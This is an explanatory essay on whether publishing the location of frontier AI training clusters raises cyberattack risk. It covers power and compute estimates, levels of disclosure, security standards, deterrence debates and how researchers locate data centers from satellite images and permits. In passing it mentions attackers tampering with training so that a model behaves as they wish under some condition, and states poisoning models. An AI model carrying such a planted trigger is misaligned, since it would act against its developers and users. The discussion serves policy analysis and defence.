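# Does publishing where a frontier AI model is trained raise the risk of cyberattack?

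## What a training cluster is and what disclosing its location means

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence when a company builds it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train these models in data centers whose computers can draw as much electricity as a city. Publishing which data center a company is using, and for which model, could help outsiders hold the company to account, but it could also help an intruder break into its computers. How much it would help the intruder depends on exactly what the company publishes and what the intruder could have found out anyway.

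A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. In outline, computers feed the model a piece of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjust the weights to reduce the error slightly. A training run repeats this an enormous number of times over weeks or months. Inference is when the company runs the finished model to answer users, and the weights no longer change.

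A training cluster is a network of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips used to train an AI model. Engineers wire the chips together because each one works on a share of the same calculation and they have to exchange results continually. A cluster usually occupies a single site, though it can span several. Answering one user takes far fewer chips, and chips at another site can answer the next user.

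A data center and a training cluster are therefore different things, even when they coincide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures the growth of AI, counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are close together (under about 10 km, as a rule of thumb), share an owner or operator, and contain specialised AI chips. The buildings may or may not form one network, and the owner may use them for experiments, training or serving customers. A training run need not occupy the whole data center, because a company can run many jobs side by side or divide the site among several users. Figures for the size of data centers, including all those below, cover the whole site rather than the part used by a given run.

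### Size, measured in power

Observers usually state the size of an AI data center in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). Chip counts are hard to compare because Google and Amazon design their own chips, while most other companies buy several generations of Nvidia's. Power can be compared across all of them. It also limits where a company can build, which is one reason Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* lists it first among its measures. A cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips, a little over two metres tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center.

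A data center's "power" can mean either of two figures, and people often quote one as if it were the other. Computer power (or "IT power") is what the computing hardware needs. Facility power adds cooling and other overheads. Where better evidence for a site is lacking, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies computer power by 1.2 for the very large cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for everyone else to estimate facility power. A "gigawatt data center" in a news story may therefore have a gigawatt of computer power, or only about 700 MW. The 99 sites in Epoch's database in late November 2026 had a total of 15.7 GW of computer power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

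Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found in September 2026 that the record for electrical power used by computers at a single site had doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity doubled faster, every seven months, probably because newer chips do more work per watt.

The order at the top of the table keeps changing. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first with about 1,037 MW of computer power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was second with about 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put that site first. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI puts the chance that the true value is within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate at 80%. The 91 MW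 gap on 6 November is well within that margin, so the ranking is unreliable. It is much safer to say that the leading sites have reached roughly a gigawatt of computer power.

Growth may not continue at the same pace. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW of computer power in the second quarter of 2028. Doubling every ten months from 1,246 MW would require roughly 4,000 MW by then. Epoch lists planned sites only once construction has started, so a larger one could still appear. But the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took between one and 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to a gigawatt of facility power, so a site not yet under construction would have little time to grow that large by 2028.

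### From a gigawatt to a training run

The model depends on how many calculations the computers perform, and estimating that number from power requires some assumptions. The conversion below is an illustration, not an estimate of any real run.

Take a site with 300 MW for 220,000 chips. That is about 1,360 watts per chip, so a gigawatt supports roughly 730,000 of them. Treat each as one H100-equivalent, meaning the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies bought in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI sets this unit at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, for the 8-bit arithmetic that it believes most frontier training runs use. Chips in a real run never reach their theoretical peak, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another; assume that they achieve 40 percent of it. A run of 90 days lasts 7.776 million seconds. Then:

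730,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations

The imaginary run is nine times larger than the training run for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Changing the assumptions moves the estimate moderately. At 30 percent utilisation, it falls to 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations. It also depends on whether the gigawatt is computer power or facility power, which includes cooling. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and the network, which gives 1,274 watts before cooling. The example's 1,360 watts per chip is close to that, so the gigawatt is best read as computer power. If it were facility power, at 1.4 times computer power, the site would hold about 520,000 chips and the run would come to 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

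Newer hardware, by contrast, raises the estimate. The starting figures roughly fit Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site, which Anthropic now uses. Epoch AI rates that site at about 280,000 H100-equivalents, because some of its chips are faster than an H100. Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 1,246 MW, or nearly 1.2 million per gigawatt. A 90-day run using a full gigawatt of such hardware at the same utilisation would reach about 7 × 10²⁷ operations.

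### Four levels of location detail

"Publishing the location" can mean anything from confirming that a building exists to handing out its floor plan. It helps to separate four levels.

1. *A site exists.* Epoch AI lists a data center called DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, and estimates its capacity, but its table of record sites names no user for it.
2. *Which company uses it.* New Carlisle is an example: Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. AI companies often rent from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a given data center is often secret.
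3. *Which training run is there, and when.* A company would reach this level if it announced that its next model would train at New Carlisle from February to April.
4. *The site's layout, suppliers and defences.* Examples are a plan of the computer halls, the name of the firm that maintains the network switches, or the procedure for admitting visitors.

Companies sometimes disclose the first two levels voluntarily. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* includes an aerial photograph of the Colossus site and a claim of 200,000 chips in one interconnected cluster. Knowing who uses a site does not settle the third level, however. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, but that list alone does not show whose model is being trained there in a given week, or whether any is.

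The proposals for disclosure also separate information from different levels. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, a short paper from the University of Cambridge, Belfield (2025) lists information that a company could share before a training run begins. One item covers the location, owner, main energy source and computing power of the cluster for that run, another covers the expected start and end dates, and a third covers the security measures. The first two items together amount to level 3, and the third belongs to level 4. Somebody could sensibly favour publishing the location and owner but oppose publishing the dates.

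At any level of disclosure, the harm from publication is the added risk, which is the risk after publication minus the risk that exists anyway, given what attackers can already find out. To use invented numbers, if a cluster faces a 4 percent chance of a successful intrusion each year while its operator keeps quiet and a 4.5 percent chance once the operator publishes, the added risk is half a percentage point. Citing the full 4.5 percent as the harm from publication would overstate it, because most of that risk existed before.

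The added risk depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service may already have the address and so learn nothing from a press release, whereas a small criminal group may never have looked for it. The risk also depends on the level of disclosure, since confirming a site already listed in a public database changes less than announcing a schedule that only insiders know. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same cluster both with and without publication, so the evidence has to come from indirect comparisons.

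### What an attacker could do

A cyberattack is an intrusion into computer systems to steal or alter data or disrupt operations. A physical attack, such as a missile strike or bombing, is not a cyberattack, even if an attacker could use the same address for either.

Intruders could have at least three aims in attacking a training cluster. They could steal the weights, which would give them the model. They could tamper with training, for instance by adding data that makes the finished model behave as they wish under some condition. Or they could disrupt the run by corrupting its saved progress or shutting down the cooling. Tampering and disruption are possible only while the run is in progress, but the weights remain worth stealing after training ends, when there are also copies wherever the company serves its users.

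Researchers have studied theft most systematically. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how to protect weights. It prioritised weights because they condense everything that went into training, which for GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief who has them needs little more than the chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). RAND listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and rated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker.

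RAND derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from those classes. Each level is the protection a system needs against the corresponding class. SL1 protects against amateurs, and an average technology company with off-the-shelf protection is at about that level. SL3 protects against the third class, which includes capable hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. SL5 protects against the rare, heavily funded operations of the most capable states.

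RAND's security-level scale measures only protection against theft. RAND acknowledged that tampering and loss of service matter but left both outside its study. A company could in principle guard its weights to a high level and still lose a month of training to an attacker who got into its chiller controls. A company that cites a security level to show that disclosure is safe has therefore addressed the risk of theft, but not of tampering or loss of service.

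### What the companies promised in Seoul

The voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a written starting point for the question of disclosure. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

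Two of the eight commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (full text in AGORA's archive copy, 2024) bear on location. Under Commitment I, the companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Under Commitment VII, they agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they should share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including the government of the country where each company has its headquarters.

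On the most natural reading, the exception in Commitment VII justifies withholding information only if publishing it would increase risk out of proportion to the good it would do. The relevant risk is therefore the risk that publication adds, since a danger that exists either way is not a reason to withhold the location.

Neither commitment mentions where a model is trained. A company could argue that it owes the public an account of its risk assessment and its security, and that neither includes the training location. Belfield reads the two commitments together and lists location among the things a company could share, arguing partly that clusters are becoming so large that outsiders will work out where training happens anyway.

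## The case for publishing the location and the case for withholding it

Belfield answers the worry about cyberattack in a few sentences and leaves the reader to draw the last step. In full, his argument runs:

1. Frontier training clusters are growing substantially. (A factual claim.)
2. A 1 GW cluster is economical only for a frontier training run, because it is too big to be the best way of serving users. (A factual claim.)
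3. As time goes on, it will therefore become increasingly obvious where a company trains its frontier model. (A prediction from the first two claims, which events can confirm or refute.)
4. Outsiders can often see a cluster's energy source in satellite data, for example gas turbines on the site or a connection to a nearby power plant. (A factual claim.)
5. So publishing the location adds little risk of cyberattack. (The inference.)

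Even if the four earlier claims are true, the conclusion also requires that an announcement would give attackers nothing they could not already see. That is plausible for the existence of a gigawatt site, but doubtful for a particular training run. Anthropic uses two sites of about this size, New Carlisle and Colossus 2. Even an intruder who was certain that sites of this size exist only for training would not know which of the two was training Anthropic's next model, or when. Growth may not make the location easier to identify, since a company that rents five such sites has five candidates.

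In rough terms, the added risk from a given attacker is the product of two numbers:

added risk ≈ (chance that the attacker would not otherwise have found out in time) × (increase in the chance of a successful attack once the attacker knows)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker has a one in four chance of failing to work out which cluster holds the training run, and that knowing this raises the chance of a successful intrusion by two percentage points. Publishing the location then adds half a percentage point to the risk. Belfield addresses only the first figure, the chance that attackers would not work out the location themselves. He doesn't argue that the location is of little use to them, though someone breaking in over a network may not need a street address. His conclusion could therefore be right even if gigawatt clusters turn out to be useful for much besides training.

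Belfield also concedes that where publishing full information could increase risk, companies should share it only with trusted actors such as home governments. He does not say how much risk would justify this restriction, or which facts about a location count as "full" information. Nor does he consider what an attacker gains from having the location and the dates together, though this combination is what an attacker is least likely to have already. He discusses the dates separately, and his only objection to publishing them is that competitors could use them to guess release plans and costs.

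### The benefits Belfield claims

Governments want to know that nobody is conducting a secret or unsafe training run on their territory. If companies declare where each run takes place, a government can check the large clusters it knows about and ask about any without a declared run. It can also judge which companies face serious cyber threats and help defend them. But a company that wanted to train in secret would leave the site off its declaration, so the government would still need to be able to find clusters itself. Disclosure therefore gives the most assurance when sites are hard to hide, and it also adds the least risk in those cases.

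Accountability is another benefit of publishing. AI companies often rent their clusters, so a regulator with a question about a training run may not know whether to ask the developer, the owner of the building or the cloud company in between. Belfield suggests that publishing who owns the cluster would make clear who is responsible for the training and best placed to answer.

Disclosure would also let outsiders check a company's statements against one another. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which models improve in a regular way with more training data and computing power. The size of the cluster, the length of the run, the total number of operations and the expected capability of the model should therefore roughly agree. A company might declare a 90-day run on a gigawatt cluster and a total of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the assumptions used earlier, such a cluster performs about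 5 × 10²⁵ operations a day, so it would reach the declared total in ten days. The company may be using a ninth of the cluster for this run, or the total may be wrong. Outsiders could ask the company to explain the mismatch, though it would not prove dishonesty.

The energy source matters mainly for estimating emissions. A training run that draws one gigawatt for 90 days uses 2.16 million megawatt-hours of electricity. If gas plants supplied all of it and emitted 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a reasonable assumption for an efficient plant, the run would emit about 860,000 tonnes. A nuclear plant would emit almost nothing for the same power. Belfield hopes that comparisons like this would lead companies to compete on lowering emissions.

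Only some of these benefits require publication. A company can reassure its home government by telling it privately. Emissions estimates would be just as good if the company released the figures after the run. Accountability and cross-checking are the strongest reasons to tell everyone in advance, because journalists and academics may investigate things that an overstretched agency does not. Belfield also expects advance notice of the dates to help people outside government prepare, including the schools and job centers that a powerful new model might affect. They would not need to know the location.

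### Security through obscurity

A more general argument for openness comes from computer security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as "The enemy knows the system being used." *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall et al., 2025) describes how security researchers built on this idea to reach a broad consensus that openness about how a system works usually protects it better than secrecy does.

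Hall and colleagues accept that keeping a well-built system's workings private may make it harder to attack, since attackers first have to figure out what they are attacking. But they object to relying on secrecy. An operator who relies on it may neglect other defences, and secrecy keeps out the people who would have found and reported flaws. An undisclosed flaw is also still there, and someone hostile may find it.

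Much of this reasoning applies poorly to a location. Openness improves a cipher because strangers study it, find mistakes and tell the designer, who fixes them, but studying an address can't improve it. Outsiders might well be able to improve the site's defences, but those are level 4 information, which Belfield himself would mostly keep from the public. Even for software flaws, Hall and colleagues describe a widely accepted practice of telling the developer privately first and publishing only after allowing time for repairs.

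Kerckhoffs was also advising designers on what to assume. A company can assume that its enemies know where it trains without telling them, and Hall and colleagues say that the principles do not require disclosing every detail. To follow them, though, the company must plan its defences as if every attacker had the address and the timetable. Publishing both would be harmless if those defences were perfect, but nobody knows how to build perfect systems, and RAND put the average technology company at about the lowest of its five security levels. The principle is therefore a good reason not to count secrecy as protection, but a much weaker reason to think that publication is harmless today.

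A location also makes a poor secret because a company can change a stolen password in a minute but cannot move a gigawatt campus. This is a reason not to make a model's security depend on a hidden address. It also means that a company that regrets publishing a location cannot make it secret again.

### The case for withholding

Outsiders who infer where a company trains its models can be wrong, and an attacker who relies on a wrong inference could waste months getting into the wrong site. A statement from the company removes that doubt, so it can help even an attacker who already believed the models were trained there.

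Disclosure may also reveal the dates of the training run, which are much harder to learn from outside. Tampering requires access during the run, and a thief would prefer to get in near the end, when the weights are most valuable. An attacker who knows only that a large cluster exists must either guess when to get in or maintain access for a long time and risk discovery.

An announcement that names the training run saves the most work for attackers who can break into a well-run company but lack the staff to track its projects. An amateur who learned the location might still not know how to break in.

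Publishing a site's name also lets an attacker look up planning applications, local news, job advertisements and publicity from the firms that built it. Each of these may be harmless alone, but an attacker can combine them, while a company deciding whether to publish will naturally consider only its own announcement. Other companies may bear part of the risk, too. SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic all use Colossus 2, so an announcement by one of them would draw attention to a site the other two depend on.

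Finally, a company cannot make a location secret again once it has been published. WikiLeaks published a 2015 internal list of sites from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that the 20-page document gave the locations of some 38 facilities in Northern Virginia, eight in San Francisco, eight in Seattle and seven buildings in Dublin, among others. Until then, AWS had mostly kept these locations secret or obscured them behind different company names.

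A company that withholds a location can still publish it later, but it cannot undo publication. That is a reason to wait when nobody knows how large the risk is. The reason is weak if outside observers will identify the site within a few months, because the company will soon lose the choice anyway. The WikiLeaks case supports both sides. AWS could not undo the disclosure, but it had also failed to prevent it, and a company that chooses secrecy has to expect an eventual leak.

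These points make a good case against announcing which training run is at which site and when, but a much weaker one against confirming that a site exists or who its main user is, at least where that information is already public.

### What operators publish

AWS is the clearest example of an operator that withholds its data centers' addresses. It publishes "regions", each with at least three "availability zones", which are groups of data centers with their own power and cooling. Customers need this information to spread their software across sites unlikely to fail together, but they do not need addresses. *AWS Global Infrastructure*, a map on an AWS staff domain, shows 39 regions and 123 zones but is labeled as only schematic when a reader zooms in. Zones in the same region can be up to 100 km apart, so knowing the region still leaves a large area to search.

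Amazon withholds data center locations for security and to guard operational details, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Data Center Count Surges Past 900 Sites*. A columnist for Data Center Dynamics called this kind of secrecy "bogus". He had once agreed to leave a site's name out of an article, although anyone could find its name and location on Google Maps. He suspected that Amazon also had a marketing motive, since a cloud without addresses sounds less like a collection of buildings. He offered no evidence for that motive, but his point about Google Maps is hard to dispute.

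The directory Data Center Map lists AWS sites, with a warning that AWS does not disclose them. It also gives the names under which AWS builds and operates, such as Vadata Inc and Amazon Data Services, which anyone can then search for in property and planning records.

xAI is at the other end, having published an aerial photograph of Colossus and a count of its chips. For Google, Microsoft and Meta, the locations of many large sites are at least easy to find. DC Hub's *Data Center Facilities Directory* lists Google in The Dalles, Oregon, and Columbus, Ohio, Microsoft in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and Meta in Kansas City. These are a third party's entries, so they are evidence that the sites are public knowledge rather than evidence that the companies chose to publish them.

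AWS's policy makes more sense for its rented sites than for New Carlisle. About a fifth of Amazon's computing power is in rented space, in hundreds of buildings that it often shares with other firms, according to documents that Transport Topics describes. A few racks in a rented room are easy to keep quiet about. The policy may do very little for New Carlisle, a gigawatt campus that already appears in a public database.

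Withholding addresses did not protect AWS from a hostile state either. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East. Brookings cites the strikes in arguing that data centers are costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) places the damaged sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard followed up with a target list naming dozens of facilities of Microsoft, Google and other American firms. The strikes suggest that a state with a strong motive can find a data center whose operator does not publish its address. Because they were physical attacks, they are not evidence of whether an address helps an intruder get into a computer system.

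### Should rival states be able to see each other's clusters?

Some strategists argue that states should be able to attack one another's AI projects, and that hiding the projects would be more dangerous than leaving them visible.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that if one state came close to building superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would fear domination and sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state knows this, they argue, none will dare to race ahead. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible forms of sabotage, including cyberattacks, model poisoning and, in more extreme cases, the destruction of data centers or chip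 supply chains.

States at war already use the less severe steps on such an escalation ladder. War on the Rocks recounts an April 2024 report that Ukrainian hackers with ties to the country's security service took down a Russian data center, OwenCloud.ru, and destroyed 300 terabytes of data. The account does not describe OwenCloud.ru as an AI training site, but the same method would apply to one.

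In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the theory against its critics. They argue that projects visible and vulnerable to rivals discourage bids for dominance, whereas an opaque and heavily defended race would invite panic. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst and strike early. They therefore favor transparency and verification, including location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. They also advise states not to harden their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

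Belfield thinks that publishing the location does little harm because it gives attackers little that they don't already have. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument for openness is instead that rival states should keep the ability to attack. If they are right, openness lowers the risk of war but adds some risk of sabotage, and a company that cites them in favor of publication should admit that it is accepting the added risk.

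Some critics doubt that a rival can judge a country's AI progress by observing its data centers. Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips, computing power and data centers are poor guides to progress because new algorithms can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which surprised American officials even though its developer had spent far less on it than American companies spent on theirs. He worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and respond with sabotage, or might overlook a breakthrough that needed no new buildings. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), argue that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two states can disagree about which of them is stronger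 and both expect to win a war. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, adds in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines in MAIM theory, the developments that would provoke sabotage, are unclear and hard to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, regardless of their theory, and a reason for more transparency. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without defining the threshold, and rivals seem reluctant to test it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the final stage, in which AI systems design their successors without human help, to take months or years, which would give rivals time to notice and respond.

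Other critics would rather make AI projects harder to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy in which the United States threatens massive retaliation, hardens its AI development and makes it difficult for an enemy to judge where and how to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines. Announcing where a model is being trained would undermine this strategy. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that each side in the Cold War kept target lists of airfields and missile silos, and considers it plausible that clusters that train or serve military AI will become targets in the same way, including for cyberattack.

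Researchers at RAND oppose relying on the threat of sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, leaving a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress and back the promise with resilience, including by concealing and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also make resilience the priority. Mazarr's plan has some tension, because he wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI programs while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, the two countries could not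 both fully achieve these aims.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM deters only if the main parties already accept it. They also expect any such arrangement to be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

For a company deciding whether to publish, the critics' doubts about visibility matter most. Hendrycks and Khoja would have states watch for AI systems that are autonomously designing their successors, but neither a cluster's address nor a start date reveals that. Publishing could still prevent a mistaken attack if it persuaded a rival that a particular site only serves ordinary users. But a suspicious government is unlikely to take a company's word for it, so this benefit would probably require inspections or other verification. Governments could arrange those between themselves without also revealing the location to criminal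 groups.

### Three questions of fact

Evidence could settle much of the disagreement about cyber risk. One open question is whether a company can hide a gigawatt data center, since keeping quiet about the site's existence protects nothing if it can't. Another is whether a cluster's size shows that its owner built it for training. If companies also use such clusters to serve customers, Belfield's second premise fails, and naming the site of a run would tell attackers more than he supposes. A third is how much knowing the location helps someone break into the computers. If it helps very little, publishing the location is nearly harmless even if the attacker didn't already know it, but if it helps a lot, informing a single capable attacker could be a serious mistake.

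## Whether a gigawatt data center can be hidden

A gigawatt data center is very hard to hide. It covers a lot of ground, takes a year or more to build, and must get rid of about a gigawatt of heat while running. Researchers use these features to locate sites and estimate their size from public information, though they usually start with a hint about where to look.

### How outsiders find a site

Epoch AI, the source of the earlier figures for New Carlisle and Colossus 2, usually learns of a site from a company announcement, the news, social media or somebody else's list. For example, it first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Such reports often give only a city or county, so the researchers search satellite images of the area. In Madison County, Mississippi, they noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings there because they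 resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they also found AWS and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

From above, a data center can look like a factory or a warehouse. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation connecting it to the grid.

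Permits provide much of the information missing from the images. American local governments typically put many of these documents online, and data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The permit gives the number and capacity of the generators. Operators often install enough of them to run the whole site, so their total capacity is a rough guide to the site's size, although Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest sites. Permit applications for gas turbines often include the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings, and some include blueprints. Part of the level 4 information is therefore already public for some sites.

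### Why cooling equipment stands outdoors

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the chip, but it must then leave the building for the outside air or a body of water, or the machines would soon overheat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the two usual arrangements. Air-cooled chillers blow air over coils filled with refrigerant, while water-cooled systems carry the heat to cooling towers, where large fans help release it into the atmosphere. Pumps and water-cooled chillers can sit indoors, but the equipment that releases the heat needs a constant flow of fresh air.

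The cooling equipment is large. Epoch AI examined one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI estimates that together they can remove 210.5 MW of heat. At that rate, removing a gigawatt of heat would take about 33 towers with 66 fans.

Some data center designs are harder to assess from the outside. Standard AWS buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into the same space.

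### From fans to chips

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains that the team concentrates on cooling because it is such a useful clue to power. Once they have an estimate of the power, they can estimate computing capacity and construction cost. Epoch AI's method works as follows, with the Omaha building as the example:

1. *Count the cooling units and identify their type.* This takes images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel or better. Omaha has seven towers with two fans each.
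2. *Estimate how much heat they can remove.* Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. Its model gives about 30 MW per tower here, or 210.5 MW in total.
3. *Convert cooling capacity into computer power.* The cooling also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity is somewhat higher than the computer power. If it is 1.1 times as high, the computers can draw 210.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW.
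4. *Convert computer power into facility power.* At Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.2 for Google, this comes to about 230 MW.
5. *Estimate the number of chips.* If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was acquiring about three months earlier. For a chip rated at 1,000 watts, it would multiply by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment. At 1,740 watts per chip, 191 MW is enough for about 110,000 chips.

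The 1.1 and the 1,000-watt chip are assumptions for this illustration, so the last three results are not estimates of what Google has in Omaha.

### How accurate and complete the estimates are

The second step is the weakest. Epoch AI says that the real cooling capacity could be twice its estimate or half of it, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but it has not found errors that large. Its estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where it obtained the true capacity, including Omaha, where a permit stated how much water the towers could handle. Where it could compare only with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, its model gave 77 to 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using these same reference values, so the model would probably be less accurate on a new site.

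Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW of power, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It therefore prefers to combine several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

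These errors affect estimates of how large a model a company could train, but they make little difference to whether the site can stay secret. If Epoch AI's estimate of one gigawatt were twice the true figure, the site would still be a 500 MW complex with acres of cooling equipment.

A more serious limit is that the database omits many sites. When it launched in November 2025, Epoch AI reported that the database covered 13 large American data centers with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the capacity in operation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

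The missing half isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looks mainly for large sites, generally excludes those that opened before 2024, and still covers mostly the United States. It says it can easily miss sites under 100 MW, and that these could add up to a lot of computing. It may also have missed a few very large sites, most plausibly in countries that publish few permits, but the coverage figure doesn't show whether it has.

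### Satellite images against company statements

The Federation of American Scientists study compared images of two sites with what companies and public bodies had said about them. Its author, a trained image analyst, had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study isn't a fully independent check on the database.

One of the sites was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards there, more than five months before the builder, Khazna Data Centers, announced the project. At that stage, however, nobody could have told from the picture alone what Khazna was going to build. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows that even the foundations were unfinished, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. (Khazna may have meant something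 else by "steel structures".)

Following the work at Ajman did not require expensive satellite images. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten metres per pixel, and the project's planned footprint of 100,000 square metres would fill about a thousand pixels.

The author concluded that satellite images are good for following construction at a known address but poorly suited to finding an unknown data center, because the buildings may look too generic. The images can't show the chips, which are indoors. However, images taken before the roof goes on can show the foundations, and it may be possible to estimate from these how many rows of computer cabinets the hall will hold.

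### How visible the power supply is

The study's other site, Colossus in Memphis, bears on Belfield's claim that outsiders can often see where a cluster gets its energy. In spring 2025, photographs from a plane chartered by local campaigners showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI's permits covered only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. According to the study, the turbines could also have been counted from satellite images. After complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

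xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. This did not hide them from Epoch AI, which included them in its notes on the site, according to 404 Media.

Belfield's claim is weaker for a site that runs on grid power. A substation shows that the site is connected to the grid, but the power plants may be far away, and an image of the site cannot show which ones supply it. A substation next to the site may also serve other customers. Outsiders can usually see on-site gas turbines, but they may need company or utility records to estimate the emissions of a site that buys its electricity.

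### Heat, and the 10 MW threshold

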